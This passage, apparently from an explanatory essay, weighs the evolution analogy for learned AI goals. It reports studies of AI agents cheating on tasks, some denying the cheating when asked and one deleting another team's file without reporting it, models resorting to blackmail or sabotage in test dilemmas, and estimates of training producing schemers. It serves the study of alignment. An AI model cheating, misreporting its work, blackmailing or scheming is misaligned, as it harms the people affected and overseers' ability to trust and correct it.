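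Humans are the product of two nested learning processes. Selection changes the genome, which sets up a brain with certain rewards, and the brain then learns for a lifetime. Pope estimates that a brain making two updates per second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. In most animals, nearly all of that learning is lost at death. Once human culture could preserve even one ten-thousandth of it, knowledge would have grown about 100,000 times faster than evolution could add it. AI developers already put most of their computing power into training one large network directly, so they have no comparable amount of lost learning to recover.

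People alive today have been learning from the modern world since birth. The usual account, in which evolution trained people in the ancestral environment and they now act in a modern one, leaves this learning out. Pope therefore describes ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs on different data. If the two groups behave differently, that is not an example of one trained system misgeneralizing.

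To repeat evolution's failure in the same way, a developer would have to create a learner whose reward made no reference to human values, give it billions of times more optimization than went into creating it, and leave it unsupervised. Pope compares evolution to a car company run by "insane space clowns" who use landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers were never going to use landmines, so they can learn almost nothing from the fact that this company's cars explode.

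### Replies to Pope, and what remains of the analogy

One reply is that a modern person is only partly a new training run, because the brain's innate rewards for sugar and sex evolved in ancestral conditions. Those rewards now operate on new inputs, such as the products of supermarkets and pharmacies, much like the beetle's way of recognising females.

This reply saves the example but changes what it illustrates. If AI training corresponds to a person's lifetime learning, a couple using contraception are still getting the reward that trained them. The fault is then in the reward, and the case looks more like reward hacking. It remains a case of goal misgeneralization only if training corresponds to evolution, the comparison Pope rejects.

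Critics also doubt that Pope's account is reassuring. If modern people differ from their ancestors because they learned from different data, then what a learner comes to want depends heavily on its data and circumstances, and AI developers change both with every new model. That is a good reason to study how training data affects goals, but the argument no longer depends on evolution.

Reasoning models, which became common after Pope wrote, may make the comparison somewhat closer. They can work on a problem at great length before answering, and training often rewards only the answer. This is a little like natural selection, which depends on how many offspring an organism has over its whole life. But an AI system starts its next problem with everything it has learned so far, whereas a child starts with a new brain. Developers can also read and reward the intermediate reasoning, while selection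 acts on a person's thoughts only through their effects on reproduction.

The most general reply is that the human outcome has to be some evidence. If people had turned out to care above all about spreading their genes, optimists about AI would surely have cited it, so the opposite result should count against optimism. Pope can answer that, given how evolution works, people were never likely to turn out that way, so we learn nothing new from the fact that they didn't.

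The strength of the human case as evidence therefore depends on how confident one is in Pope's explanation. Suppose the human gap was certain to appear if powerful searches generally produce such gaps. If powerful searches don't generally produce them, suppose the human gap was still certain to appear if Pope is right about evolution, and had a 10% chance of appearing if Pope is wrong.

| Confidence in Pope's explanation | Chance of the human gap without a general tendency | Increase in the odds of a general tendency |
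|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10 times |
| 50% | 55% | 1.8 times |
| 80% | 82% | 1.2 times |
| 100% | 100% | None |

These numbers are also invented, but going by them, it seems too strong to say the human case is "no evidence" unless Pope is certainly right. Someone who gives Pope an even chance of being right should probably treat it as weak evidence.

Some people draw an encouraging lesson from human evolution, which is that developers might be able to instil particular values that last. People did not evolve a desire for genetic fitness, but they did evolve desires for friendship, status and their children's welfare, and these have survived the move from small bands to cities. The human taste for sugar also survived, but it is a less encouraging example because it now contributes to diabetes.

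The analogy is still useful as an existence proof and a source of hypotheses. It gives people a reason to check whether AI training can produce a capable system that understands its training objective but is indifferent to it. The result of that check will be much better evidence than the analogy.

Concern about learned goals doesn't depend on the analogy either. *Scheming AIs* estimates a 25% chance that standard training methods, applied to a goal-directed AI system that understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than people, would produce a schemer, a system that performs well in training partly to gain power later. Many goals would make scheming attractive, but the extra reasoning it takes might lower a system's score in training. The estimate weighs these two considerations, neither of which depends on evolution.

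### How often trained models cheat

Tests of trained models don't rely on evolution and training sharing a mechanism, because the models tested are themselves products of training. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI safety company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%.

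That is a nearly 80-fold difference between models that were all trained by gradient descent. Rates also differ widely within companies. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1%, and its successor Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. These estimates are quite uncertain (the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), so the order of neighbouring models means little, but the uncertainty cannot explain the gap between the top and the bottom. The biology of drivers or beetles would not have helped anyone predict which models would cheat less.

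Cheating rates also depend on the situation. In Vaid's experiments, agents rarely cheated when they worked alone. But when agents in a team knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work.

Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models tested by the UK government's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. Nobody had told the models to cheat. The institute counted a model as cheating if it went outside the task's permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. An automated monitor checked for cheating and probably missed some cases, so the true rates may be higher.

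These tests measure how often agents cheat, but the same behaviour can come from an unwanted goal or from carelessness. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion. The agent may have cared only about completing the task, or it may have failed to check who needed the file.

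### When alignment training carries over

Whether good behaviour extends beyond the training situations bears more directly on the question about learned goals. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tested this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model. They gave the model fictional dilemmas in which it could pursue a goal by unethical means, such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did so in 22% of trials on average. They then trained copies of the model on different kinds of text and repeated the test. Amounts of text are given in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

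| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with reasons | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Thoughtful advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

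Examples of the right behaviour had little effect without the reasons for it. Training on dilemmas like those in the test lowered misbehaviour in the test but did not improve results on separate, broader audits. Training on the advice lowered misbehaviour as much with a small fraction of the text, and the resulting model also did best on the audits. A later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost never blackmailed people in the test after training on similar dilemmas, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

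Kutasov and colleagues also concluded that the original model misbehaved because its safety training had consisted mostly of conversations and had not covered agents that use tools. In a dramatic scenario, the model fell back on what it had learned from human writing about how an AI behaves, probably including science fiction. In one test, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude, along with stories about AI systems that behave well, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

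This explanation has no counterpart in the biological cases. Beetles don't learn how to behave from stories, and animals don't evolve by being told why one action is better than another. In these experiments, though, explanations and stories were among the things that mattered most.

The results come from a developer testing its own models on a small set of artificial dilemmas, and success there may not be typical. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Anthropic's attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. These findings support the worry about learned goals better than any of the biological cases, because they concern the systems people are worried about.

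Direct evidence may become harder to collect as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so researchers have less to read when they want to know why it did something. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly. Today's results may also not hold for much more capable systems, although an AI model differs from its successor in far fewer ways than a mouse differs from an AI model.
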